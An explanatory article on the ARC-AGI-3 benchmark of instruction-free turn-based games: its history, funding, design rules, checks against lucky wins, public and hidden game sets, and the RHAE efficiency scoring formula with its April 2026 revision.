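# The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of interactive games, launched in March 2026

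## What ARC-AGI-3 is and where it came from

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of artificial intelligence made up of small, turn-based computer games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit organisation that builds such tests, released it on 25 March 2026. The player, whether a person or an AI system, sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible moves, but gets no instructions, rules or stated goal. The player has to experiment to work out how the game responds and what counts as winning, then apply this to later, harder levels.

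Researchers call such a test a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring rule that lets them compare different systems. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the first results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at the time, and at launch none that the Foundation tested reached 1%. The two figures measure different things, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also notes. The 100% means that people solved all 135 of the benchmark's games. The AI figure is an efficiency score based on how many moves a model needed compared with a person, so a model that takes many more moves to finish a level gets little credit for it.

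Those launch figures are out of date. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in one test setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 81.2%, in the setup that treats all providers alike.

The two setups use the same model but different harnesses, the software around the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness determines which tools the model can use, what information it keeps between requests and how it handles long sessions. With the plainer harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

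### The Foundation and its funding

ARC-AGI-3 launched at the San Francisco headquarters of the start-up investor Y Combinator. The main event was a conversation between François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Chollet is also known for Keras, a programming library for neural networks. He and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, started ARC Prize in 2024 as a $1 million competition and paid for it themselves. In January 2025 they turned it into a nonprofit foundation with Greg Kamradt as president, as ARC Prize announced in *ARC Prize Foundation - a North Star for AGI* (2025).

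In November 2025 ARC Prize announced its first five donations from AI laboratories, to pay for more and better games, the technical infrastructure of ARC-AGI-3 and wider use by researchers. ARC Prize's donation page, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, listed $100,000 from Google in March 2026, along with smaller sums from the AI companies Nous Research and Prime Intellect. *ARC Prize Foundation*, an August 2026 profile by AI Engineer, lists $1 million from Elon Musk's xAI and $2 million from Ndea, an AI company that Chollet and Knoop founded.

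The Foundation therefore grades the products of companies that help to pay for it, and those companies care about the grades. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were all reporting ARC-AGI results in the documents released with their new models. To address this conflict, ARC Prize's testing policy gives sponsors no privileged access to the hidden problems and no influence over what the Foundation tests, how it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members must disclose any interest in a laboratory whose models the Foundation tests and stay out of decisions about that laboratory. A panel of three academics reviews the method, but not each result.

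The policy also rules out any "special influence over the development of our benchmarks". This is hard to reconcile with the donation page, which offered selected donors a place in advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for future benchmarks, and told large donors they might be invited onto the board. Neither text gives donors any influence over scores. The Foundation also publishes its testing software and recordings of the models' runs, so outsiders can check part of its work.

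### The static puzzles of 2019

The earlier benchmarks in the series use still pictures instead of games. Chollet published the first, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 with a paper that proposed judging intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few demonstration pairs, usually about three, each with an input grid and its output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to construct the matching output. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and language models receive as numbers.

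Here is an invented puzzle, much smaller than most real ones. The number 0 stands for an empty cell, 3 for green and 6 for magenta.

```
Demonstration 1             Demonstration 2
input       output          input       output
3 3 3 0     3 3 3 0         0 3 3 3     0 3 3 3
3 0 3 0     3 6 3 0         0 3 0 0     0 3 0 0
3 3 3 0     3 3 3 0         0 3 3 3     0 3 3 3

Test input
3 3 3 3 0 3 3 3
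3 0 0 3 0 3 0 0
3 3 3 3 0 3 3 3
```

A space turns magenta only when a green shape completely encloses it. In the correct answer, the two empty cells inside the left-hand shape become 6 and every other cell stays the same.

Solving this puzzle takes no schooling, only a notion of objects and of inside and outside. These are part of what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic concepts that children typically pick up before the age of four. Every puzzle in the collection follows its own logic, so the next one would have nothing to do with closed shapes. Chollet wanted to measure fluid intelligence, which ARC Prize describes as the ability to adapt to new situations and solve novel problems efficiently, so knowledge and practised skill are supposed to be of little help.

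That only works if the solver has not seen the problems before, so the scores that count come from a test set that the Foundation does not publish. To test a commercial model, however, the Foundation must send the problems to the company's servers. It requires the company to agree not to retain any data, but concedes that some leakage is possible over time, so it calls this set "semi-private". It keeps a separate, more tightly restricted set for competitions.

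### What resisted and what broke through

Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, but the winning program solved only about 20% of the puzzles. It used brute-force search, trying many combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the demonstrations. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, did worse. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

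In those same four years, larger models and more training data raised scores on most other benchmarks. ARC Prize explains the difference by comparing a language model of that generation to a store of small programs learned from human text. The model fetched the program that best fitted a request and applied it. This worked when the store held a suitable program, but an ARC puzzle requires a combination of steps that nobody has written down before.

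The breakthrough came from having models do more computation on each puzzle. In test-time reasoning, a model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it can abandon an approach that fails and try another. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model built around this method, had scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI kept the technical details secret, so ARC Prize could only speculate that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, guided by some evaluator.

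The result has several caveats. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The preview needed 1,024 samples per puzzle to score 87.5%, which ARC Prize later estimated to cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives a higher estimate of $20,000. The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was a different version, which scored 53% at its medium setting.

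Even 53% is about ten times GPT-4o's score, and o3 was not the only system to score this high. In the 2024 competition, small open-source systems had reached 53.5% on the private puzzles with test-time training, in which the program briefly retrains itself on the demonstrations for the puzzle it is solving. Technically, o3's method and test-time training have little in common except that both adapt to each puzzle while solving it, so it is hard to attribute the jump to OpenAI's budget or training data alone.

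ARC Prize already had a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, which it released in March 2025. The new puzzles still used grids but required more reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence or working out what a shape stands for. To calibrate them, the Foundation tested more than 400 untrained people and kept only the puzzles that at least two of them had solved. People need about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for one from ARC-AGI-1.

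ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI systems for less than two years. The best commercial model scored 37.6% in December 2025. By November 2026, the table in ARC Prize's *Results* showed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Open-source programs, which must run within the annual competition's tight computing limits, improved from 24% to 91% in one year.

### Signs that models had absorbed the puzzles

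The Foundation itself raised the question of how much of that rise reflects better reasoning and how much reflects familiarity with the puzzles. While testing Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025, its staff found the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." in the model's reasoning. The model had received only grids of integers and instructions that did not mention ARC-AGI or say which number stands for which colour, yet it used the right colours. Knoop presented this in ARC Prize's *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (2025) as a strong sign that ARC material is well represented in what the model learned.

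The inference seems sound. A model that knew the ten colours but not their numbering would get two of them right by luck about once in 90 tries. But the colour code and hundreds of the puzzles are public, so a model could have learned the code from ordinary web text. The line does not show that hidden puzzles leaked, or that Gemini 3 would have scored lower without the exposure. Knoop wrote that the Foundation could not tell whether the exposure was intentional and did not know precisely how much it helped.

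The worry behind this is a new form of overfitting. A model overfits when it learns the particulars of its training examples instead of the general pattern, so it does well on familiar material and badly on anything new. The usual remedy is a hidden test set, because a model cannot have memorised answers it never saw. The Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how training can get around that remedy even if no puzzles leak.

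A developer can ask a model to write thousands of variations on the closed-shapes puzzle, such as ones with rings inside rings or spaces coloured by size. Each puzzle has one correct grid, so a program can check the model's answers. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process, and can do the same for every other type of puzzle. Once there are millions of practice puzzles, any hidden puzzle closely resembles one the model has already worked through. The model can then solve it with little or no adaptation, although the benchmark was meant to measure adaptation.

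The method is public and within the rules. NVARC, the Nvidia team that won the 2025 competition, openly used generated puzzles together with test-time training and reached 24% with a small model. The Foundation believes the large laboratories did the same on a far larger scale, but it has not shown this. It also grants that the shortcut works only for models with some real ability to reason, since older models could not have applied what they practised to even moderately different puzzles. For its own work, it concluded that hidden problems must differ in kind from the published ones, not merely be new examples of the same sort.

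### Why games

The Foundation had wanted a different format well before it read Gemini 3's reasoning. Its December 2024 report on o3 already mentioned work on a third benchmark that would depart completely from the 2019 design, so contamination cannot have been the original motive. According to the technical paper, the reason is that a grid puzzle provides all the information from the start and always sets the same task, which is to produce the missing output. Someone in an unfamiliar situation has to find information and decide what to aim for, and a game without instructions requires both.

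Developers could try an early version in summer 2025, when ARC Prize's *ARC‑AGI‑3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025) offered $7,500 in prizes for programs that could play three public games and two hidden ones. The full benchmark launched eight months later.

The Foundation builds a new version of the benchmark once AI systems catch up with the last one, and ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. For each version, it looks for tasks that people find easy and current AI systems find hard. A score near zero at launch is therefore partly a result of how the tasks were chosen, and is not a measure of how far AI in general lags behind people.

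## How the games work and how they were made

ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. People see the grid as a picture, while programs receive it as whole numbers from 0 to 15. The player then makes one move, and the grid changes. If the move sets off a short animation, such as an object sliding across the screen, the player receives every frame before the next turn.

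Nothing changes between turns, so a player can think for as long as they like. The Foundation chose this format because it wanted to test reasoning, not perception or quick reflexes. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, defines an action as a move that affects the game. A model's internal reasoning and tool use do not count as actions.

ARC Prize's documentation page *Actions* lists the possible moves. Four keys stand for up, down, left and right. The effect of a fifth key depends on the game. It might rotate an object or attach one object to another. Some games also let the player click on any cell or undo the last move. After a game over, only the reset command works.

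Each game uses only some of these moves. People and AI systems can see which kinds of move are available, but not which cells respond to a click, so games that rely on clicks are much harder to explore by trial and error. A game with four direction keys offers four possible moves per turn, whereas a game with clicks offers 4,096 (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025, *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*).

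ARC Prize calls each game an environment. Every game has at least six levels, which the player must complete in order. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the 25 public games have six to ten levels each. The only sure sign of completing a level is that the next one appears. The games are deterministic. As *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) explains, every attempt starts from the same state, and the same sequence of moves always produces the same result.

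### A walk through one game

One of the public games has the deliberately meaningless name ls20. The developers have a longer title for each game, but the Foundation does not publish these titles because they could give away the goal.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists the objects on the opening screen. A small blue and orange square stands on a floor of square tiles. A black box above it contains a blue shape, and a white and grey plus sign is elsewhere on the floor. The screen also has a yellow bar, three small red squares and a second blue shape, which is the same as the one in the box but twice as large and rotated by a quarter turn.

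A new player might start by pressing an arrow key. The blue and orange square moves one tile and the yellow bar gets shorter, which suggests the player controls the square and has a limited number of moves. The designers call this exploration, because the player has to act to get information.

The box is only five tiles away, but it starts locked. The player first has to step on the plus sign, which changes the larger blue shape in another part of the screen. Once the two blue shapes match, the player can enter the box and complete the level. The designers use the term "modelling" for working out these rules. The player builds a world model, an internal account of how the game works, and uses it to predict the result of a move.

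The player gets no instruction to make the shapes match. Goal-setting here means noticing the resemblance, guessing that a match might be the aim and testing the guess. The last of the four abilities the designers want to test is planning and execution, which in ls20 means finding a route over the plus sign to the box before the moves run out, and changing the plan if something unexpected happens. A player who runs out of moves has to start the level again. The red squares show the remaining lives.

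Later levels add new elements and keep the old ones. Rudakov and colleagues describe the 2025 preview version of ls20, in which the second level introduces objects that refill the supply of moves. In the third, the shape also has a colour, which the player has to set correctly. By the eighth level, the player can see only part of the map. The version ARC Prize launched in March 2026 has seven levels, so the order may differ.

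The additions make planning harder. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, describes writing programs to play the preview games. In ls20, a program had to check whether it had enough moves left to reach an object and then the next one, and predict how each object would change the shape along the way. He found that simpler methods were enough even for the hardest level, although the task could have required a very complex planning program. About 80% of his code dealt with recognising what was on the screen.

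Other public games work differently. In vc33, the player uses switches to move white tiles between containers, which raises or lowers a coloured block until it lines up with a mark on the wall. In bp35, gravity can pull upwards, and clicking on a green support removes it. In tu93, an enemy follows the path the player took.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier et al., 2026) catalogues the rules of all 25 public games and lists 320 that a player needs to finish them, or about 13 per game. It counts small rules separately, so "pressing left moves the player one cell to the left" is one rule and "a solid block stops the player" is another. The number of puzzle ideas per game is therefore well below 13.

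### The studio and its design rules

The Foundation set up a small studio and hired eleven game developers to make the games. It started with Unity, a widely used commercial game engine, but found it too slow for such simple games and wrote its own engine in Python. The Foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, described the process in an interview for Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation Built a Game Studio*.

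Each game began as a half-page description that the whole team could criticise. A developer built a version for colleagues to try, and then people who had never seen the game tested it. If they could not finish it, the developer had to rework it. Developers typically worked on three or four games at once. Thinking of ideas was often harder than programming them, and in 2025 the Foundation invited the public to send in suggestions. It asked for games that people would enjoy and could learn in less than a minute.

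The central design rule is that a game, like the earlier grid puzzles, may rely only on Core Knowledge. The technical paper lists four kinds of concept:

- **Objects:** things stay in existence, move as a whole, and can collide with or hide one another.
- **Geometry:** shapes can be symmetrical, turned, connected, or inside one another.
- **Physics:** things fall, bounce and keep moving.
- **Agents:** some objects act with a purpose, such as chasing the player.

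Designers may not use numbers, letters, recognisable pictures of real things such as flowers or keys, or conventions such as green for "go". These restrictions are meant to stop a system from benefiting from the text it was trained on.

The remaining rules concern difficulty. The first level must be easy because it is a tutorial that replaces the instructions. Later levels should be hard because the player must combine what earlier levels taught, not because the rules are obscure. Every game therefore needs several mechanics. The Foundation considers it a design mistake to repeat a single idea on a larger scale, as in a series of ever bigger mazes.

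Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the benchmark. Games with the same logic can share code, so the Foundation compared games within the benchmark by the length of the programs that solve them. Suppose one 300-line program solves game A and another 300-line program solves game B. If a single program can solve both in 300 lines or fewer, at most half their combined length, the games are probably too similar.

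This test is very lenient. If the two solutions have 200 lines in common, a joint program needs those 200 lines plus 100 for each game, or 400 in total. That is only a third shorter than 600, so the games pass although they share two thirds of their logic. If every program is as short as possible, a pair fails only when one program solves both games without any additions. Hand-written programs are rarely that compact, so a few more pairs may fail in practice, but the test mainly rules out near-duplicates. The variety of the games depends more on the developers' judgement.

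### Checks against lucky wins

The Foundation also used software to find levels that a player could win by luck. In one check, a program made up to 50,000 random moves to catch trivially easy levels. In another, it made up to a million random moves, and every level after the tutorial had to remain unbeaten. The Foundation ran a further million moves to find crashes and other faults. These long tests are practical because the Foundation designed its engine to process at least 1,000 frames per second. At that speed, a million moves with one frame each take about 17 minutes.

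Random runs give only a rough idea of how likely a lucky win is. For a better estimate, the Foundation mapped the states a level can be in. The mapping program starts from the opening state, tries each available move and records where it leads, then does the same from each new state. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the program stores that state only once. The result is a graph, with states as points and moves as the arrows between them.

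A graph like this can be used to calculate the chance that a player who chooses moves at random will win. The chance from any state is the average of the chances from the states that its moves lead to. For example, if one of four moves wins and the other three lose, the chance is 1 in 4. One step earlier, if only one of four moves leads to that state and the others lose, the chance is 1 in 16. Some levels have too many states to map completely, but a partial map still gives a range that the chance must fall within.

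The Foundation accepted a level only if random play won at most once in 10,000 attempts. In the simplest case, with four keys and only one winning sequence, a level meets this limit if the sequence is at least seven moves long. Real levels are easier to win at random, because a player can often take a detour and still win.

The first level of ls20 exceeds the limit. The Foundation mapped it completely and calculated that a random player wins exactly 1 time in 355, about 28 times as often as the limit allows. The technical paper states the limit without mentioning exceptions, but its design rules allow for a random player sometimes getting through a tutorial level. The Foundation evidently did not hold tutorial levels to the same standard, which makes sense because they are meant to show the player how the game works and count least towards the score.

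A level that passes these checks can still be beaten by a systematic search, which is much more effective than random play. Rudakov and colleagues showed this on the 52 levels of the six games in the 2025 preview. With 4,000 moves per game, a random player typically completed 9 levels. Their program, which mapped the states it had visited and favoured moves it had not yet tried, completed 19. In a full eight-hour run it typically completed 30, although it never learned what any of the games were about. The Foundation addresses this problem mainly through scoring, which penalises wasted moves.

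### Public and hidden games

The Foundation divided the 135 finished games into three sets. The public set has 25 games that anyone can play. The other two, as with the grid puzzles, are a semi-private set for testing commercial models and a fully private set for the annual competition, each with 55 hidden games. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the Foundation hired, told Push to Talk that the competition games run only on the Foundation's own servers, so competitors have to submit their code.

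The published puzzles in the earlier benchmarks were training material, and ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one. Its public games are meant to show people what the benchmark is like, so the Foundation chose ones that are easier, clearer and more fun.

The hidden games are harder than the public ones for both people and AI. They use a wider range of mechanics, overlap little with the public games, and require the player to combine mechanics in more complex ways. After its experience with the grid puzzles, the Foundation made the hidden games different so that developers could not prepare a model by training it on many generated lookalikes.

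A high score on the public set is weak evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar games. To show this, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. This requires no intelligence because the games are deterministic, so the same moves always work. The Foundation leaves public-set scores off its official leaderboard.

Systems can score much lower on the hidden games than on the public ones. Banwait built an AI player that scored 63.5% on the public games in one run, but its best result on the hidden competition games was 16.5%. The two scores are not strictly comparable because they weight the levels differently. The hidden games are also harder, so even a system that had never seen any of the games would probably do worse on them. A drop of this kind therefore does not prove that a system is overfitted to the public games.

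### Whether the games assume knowledge of video games

The design rules exclude cultural conventions, but ls20 contains several from video games: a bar that shows the remaining moves, a row of three lives, and a shape that works like a key. Young children don't pick up these concepts without help. The controls are also familiar to many people, because those who play on a computer can move with the arrow keys or with W, A, S and D, the usual movement keys in computer games.

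Sawtell-Rickson noticed how much he took for granted when he wrote his programs. In the preview version of ls20, a row of small purple dots showed the remaining moves. He knew without thinking what the dots meant, that they would stay in the same part of the screen, and that they would disappear one by one. A system that had never seen a video game would have to discover all of this.

However, conventions like these reveal little about most of the games. Banwait's program guesses each object's role from the opening screen, using a list of eight roles common in video games, such as the player, the goal and the remaining lives. On 23 public games he had not used to develop it, between 6% and 50% of its guesses were correct. A person would probably guess better than a set of hand-written rules, so this is only a rough indication of how much the conventions reveal.

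The study by Liu and colleagues provides better evidence. They paid people to play the public games while thinking aloud, and analysed 144 completed playthroughs. In 37 of these (26%), the player compared something in the game to something outside it. One player thought an object in bp35 was a teleporting pipe like those in the Mario games, but tried it and found it wasn't.

The researchers also compared when a rule first took effect with when the player first showed that they understood it. Players understood the rule in advance in only 57 of 1,425 cases, or 4%. On average, they first showed understanding about 91 moves after the rule first took effect. If the players had simply been recognising familiar games, they should have been much faster.

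These figures probably understate the role of experience. People rarely mention things that seem obvious to them, such as that an arrow key moves a character. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up, who may more often have had little experience with games. A more direct test would compare regular players with people who have never played a video game.

AI systems can use the same kind of knowledge. Liu and colleagues examined 119 successful runs by language models with specially designed harnesses and found comparisons to outside knowledge in 22% of them, almost the same share as for people. One system related lf52 to peg solitaire, in which pieces jump over one another. Another interpreted ft09 as a version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing one light also switches its neighbours. The Foundation wanted to avoid similarities with existing games, but these examples suggest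 it did not always succeed.

Knowledge of existing games can also mislead models. Kamradt said that early models often misidentified the game as Pac-Man or Battleships and could not correct the mistake.

The public games come close to what the designers intended but do not rely on Core Knowledge alone. Players know from experience with video games what kinds of things to look for, but they still have to work out most of the rules of each game. That experience is unlikely to be the main reason people did so much better than AI at launch, because language models have also learned a great deal about video games from text. It may matter more for the human baseline, since people who had never played a video game would probably need more moves. Liu and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks include rules that contradict common expectations, so that neither people nor AI can rely on what they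 already know. Outsiders cannot check how much the hidden games depend on video game conventions.

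## How a score is computed

The Foundation calls its official score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It depends on how many levels an AI system completes and how many actions it needs compared with a person. The system gets a score for each level, its score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, and its final score is the average over all games. The Foundation revised the rules on 14 April 2026, three weeks after launch, and this section describes the current version.

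### The score for a single level

The calculation starts with a human baseline for each level. The Foundation ranks the first-time players who completed the level from fewest actions to most, and the middle player's count is the baseline. If the number of players is even, the Foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts, which it calls the "upper median". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level that four players complete, where third place sets the baseline. If the four needed 12, 15, 21 and 40 actions, the baseline is 21.

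Each level's baseline excludes people who got stuck on that level, so it is stricter than the performance of an average person. Taken together, the baselines also do not describe any one player, because the median player can differ from level to level.

If h is the baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took, the basic formula is:

```
level score = (h / a)²
```

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline is half as efficient, and squaring that gives a score of 25%. It scores zero on any level it does not complete.

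| AI's actions compared with the baseline | Level score |
|---|---|
| the same number | 100% |
| 1.25 times as many | 64% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| 2 times as many | 25% |
| 3 times as many | 11% |
| 5 times as many | 4% |

An AI that uses fewer actions than the baseline can score more than 100% on a level, up to a cap of 115%. It reaches the cap when it uses about 7% fewer actions.

In official runs, the Foundation stops an AI once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a person. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore about 4%, which an AI gets if it finishes just within this limit. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, illustrates the formula with an AI that takes 100 actions against a baseline of 10 and gets 1%, but an official run would have ended after 50 actions.

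### From levels to a final score

Later levels count more. The first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on:

```
game score = (1 × score 1 + 2 × score 2 + ... + n × score n) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)
```

Suppose a game has five levels. An AI matches the baseline on levels 1 and 3, needs twice as many actions on level 2, and runs out of actions on level 4, so it never reaches level 5.

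| Level | Weight | Baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 200, not completed | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | none | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.5 and the weights add up to 15, so the game score is 30%.

A game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of the levels that the AI completed. Here the completed levels have weights of 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6 out of a total of 15, so the cap is 40%. The AI's score of 30% is below the cap and stays the same. Only an AI that completes every level can score 100% on a game.

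The final score is the plain average of the game scores, so a ten-level game counts as much as a six-level one. On the semi-private set of 55 games, the game in the example would add just over half a percentage point to the final score.

For the annual competition and the leaderboard of unverified results, ARC Prize also requires a system to play each game only once. The system can restart a level but not the whole game, and a skipped game scores zero. Without these rules, a system could learn a game in one run and then replay the best moves in another.

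The paper's formula and examples use five levels, although its design rules require at least six. The method works for any number of levels, but the weights change. The last level makes up 33% of the score in a five-level game, 29% in a six-level game and 18% in a ten-level game. An AI that completes only the first three levels of a six-level game can score at most 6 out of 21, or 29%.

### Why the formula takes this form

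The Foundation based RHAE on Success weighted by Path Length (SPL), a metric for robots navigating to a goal. SPL gives no credit to a robot that fails to reach the goal. A robot that reaches it gets more credit for a more direct route, with half credit for a route twice as long as the shortest one.

RHAE differs from SPL by squaring the ratio and by comparing the AI with a person who is new to the game instead of with the best possible route. Nobody can play an unfamiliar game perfectly, because some actions are needed to work out the rules. Both the human baseline and the AI's count include these exploratory actions. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, the Foundation followed the same principle in the 2025 preview, where it compared only first runs so that it would measure learning and not memorisation.

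ARC Prize's release notes show that the Foundation added the squaring and the level weights to its software on 9 March 2026, just over two weeks before launch. Without squaring, a system that needs twice as many actions as a person would get 50%. The Foundation considered this too generous because it wanted the score to separate systems that play almost as efficiently as people from those that are clearly wasteful.

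The Foundation compares actions level by level because levels differ greatly in length. In vc33, the game with the switches and containers, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than 5. Suppose an AI takes 10 actions on a first level with a baseline of 5, and 50 on a later level with a baseline of 50. Its total of 60 looks nearly perfect against the combined baseline of 55, although it was only half as efficient as a person on the first level. Scoring each level separately reveals that inefficiency and removes an incentive to waste actions on one level after saving them on another.

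The weights further reduce the importance of the early levels, this time because an AI may complete the tutorial level by chance. A level's weight depends on its position in the game, not on how many actions it takes.

The cap on level scores protects against exploits. If people need 20 actions for a level and an AI finds a trick that takes 2, the ratio is 10, and its square is 100. Without a cap, this one level would outweigh the rest of the game.

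The action budget is there to save money. The paper estimates that a full evaluation of a frontier model could cost tens of thousands of dollars in early 2026, and says the cutoff may make some scores slightly lower. Chollet told critics that the cutoff makes practically no difference, because a level that takes more than five times the baseline would earn less than 4% anyway.

That is true of the level itself, but the cutoff also keeps the AI from reaching later levels. An AI might need six times the baseline to work out the rules on level 2 of a six-level game, but then be able to play as well as a person. It would lose the 86% of the game score that comes from levels 3 to 6. The cutoff is harmless only if AIs that are slow on early levels would also be slow on later ones.

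### The revision of April 2026

The launch version of the paper used a different baseline and different caps. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April, and the revised paper followed on 20 April.

| Rule | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline for a level | second-lowest action count | upper median among those who completed it |
| Highest score for a level | 100% | 115% |
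| Highest score for a game | no separate cap | weighted share of completed levels |
| Squaring, level weights and action budget | in place | unchanged |

Chollet had defended the stricter baseline at launch as very achievable. ARC Prize then found that it gave luck too much influence. On at least one level, players had to choose before they could know which option was better, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. If the second-best player happened to choose correctly, an equally capable player who chose wrongly lost much of the score.

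If four players needed 12, 15, 21 and 40 actions, the old baseline is 15 and the new one is 21. An AI that takes 30 actions scores 25% under the old rule and 49% under the new one.

However, the new baseline is not always easier. If only two or three people complete a level, the upper median is the second-best player. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three of the people tested reached the end, so the baseline for the last level, which has the most weight, should be the same under both rules.

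The higher cap addresses a different problem, which is that some players beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level except one but still scored below 100%, because their good levels could not make up for the bad one. For example, a player might do far better than the baseline on five levels of a six-level game but need 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline on level 4. That player scores 89% under a cap of 100%, but 100% under a cap of 115%, because the other levels then more than make up for level 4.

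This change made the cap on game scores necessary. When level scores were capped at 100%, a game score could not exceed the weighted share of completed levels. With only the new level cap, an AI that completed four of five levels could have scored 77%, although those levels are worth only 67%.

ARC Prize reported that the revision raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. This is plausible for AI, because most levels that scored zero before still scored zero afterwards. The increase is surprisingly small for people, because the average level score in the example with four players rises from 66% to 89%. ARC Prize did not publish the calculation behind its figure.

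### 115% or 132%

The Foundation's texts differ on how large the bonus for a level can be. The March paper gives the level score as min(1.0, h/a)², which caps the ratio h/a at 1 and then squares it. Squaring first and then capping would give the same result, because 1 squared is 1. The April paper replaces 1.0 with 1.15, so its formula, taken literally, allows a level score of 1.15², or about 132%.

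ARC Prize writes in its scoring documentation that an AI "can receive at most 1.15" for a level, and the release notes for its scoring software describe an increase in the level score cap from 100% to 115%. The software therefore very probably squares the ratio before applying the cap, and the formula in the paper is a mistake.

The cap changes what a perfect score means. Suppose an AI earns the maximum bonus on the first five levels of a six-level game. With a cap of 115%, it can take about 26% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game. With a cap of 132%, it could take more than twice as many actions as the baseline.

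Even under the lower cap, a score of 100% means that an AI completed every level and that its better levels made up for any weaker ones. ARC Prize is not quite right that it means the AI was at least as efficient as the median person on every level.

### Objections to the metric

Critics at launch complained that squaring makes partial success look like almost no success. For example, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the AI company's system completed 113 of 182 levels in the public games, or 62%, but scored 36%. The penalty for extra actions and the lower weight of early levels can both contribute to such a gap.

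Very different systems can get the same low score. Suppose every game has six levels. A system that completes all of them with four and a half times as many actions as the baseline scores about 5%. So does a system that completes only the tutorial level of each game, as efficiently as a person. For the same reason, The Decoder warned against comparing RHAE with scores on the earlier ARC benchmarks, which count correct answers.

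Chollet replied that the metric is meant to discount brute force and reward progress on the harder levels. This is a good reason to penalise wasted actions, but a low score is still ambiguous. Readers also need the number of levels a system completed to know how far it got.

The pseudonymous forum writer momom2 points out in *momom2's Shortform* that RHAE cannot show superhuman performance. An AI that needs a third of the actions a person needs gets the same 100% as one that is only slightly better than the baseline. This limit mattered little at launch, when the Foundation wanted to measure how far AI was behind people, but it matters more now that GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% in one setup. But momom2 exaggerates in calling RHAE close to a binary measure of whether an AI matches the best human. An AI that needs 25% more actions than the baseline still gets 64%, and since April the baseline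 has been the median successful player, not one of the best.

Another complaint is that the official prompt gives winning as the goal but does not mention that the number of actions affects the score, so a model might explore more than it needs to. ARC Prize replies that people and AI received identical information. If so, the comparison between them is fair, but a low score could still partly reflect how a model interpreted the task rather than its ability.

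RHAE also counts only actions, not time or computation. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that an intelligent system should be efficient with many resources, including data, time, computing power and risk, and presents the action count as a single measure that covers them all.

That claim holds for data and risk, since a player who takes fewer actions sees fewer game states and has fewer chances to lose, but it does not hold for time and computing power, because a system can often save actions by thinking longer. Leaving time and computing power out of the score favours AI. People in the Foundation's tests had only about 20 minutes per game, while Chollet confirmed that models may use unlimited computation between actions. The Foundation's leaderboard separately plots each score against the cost of the run.

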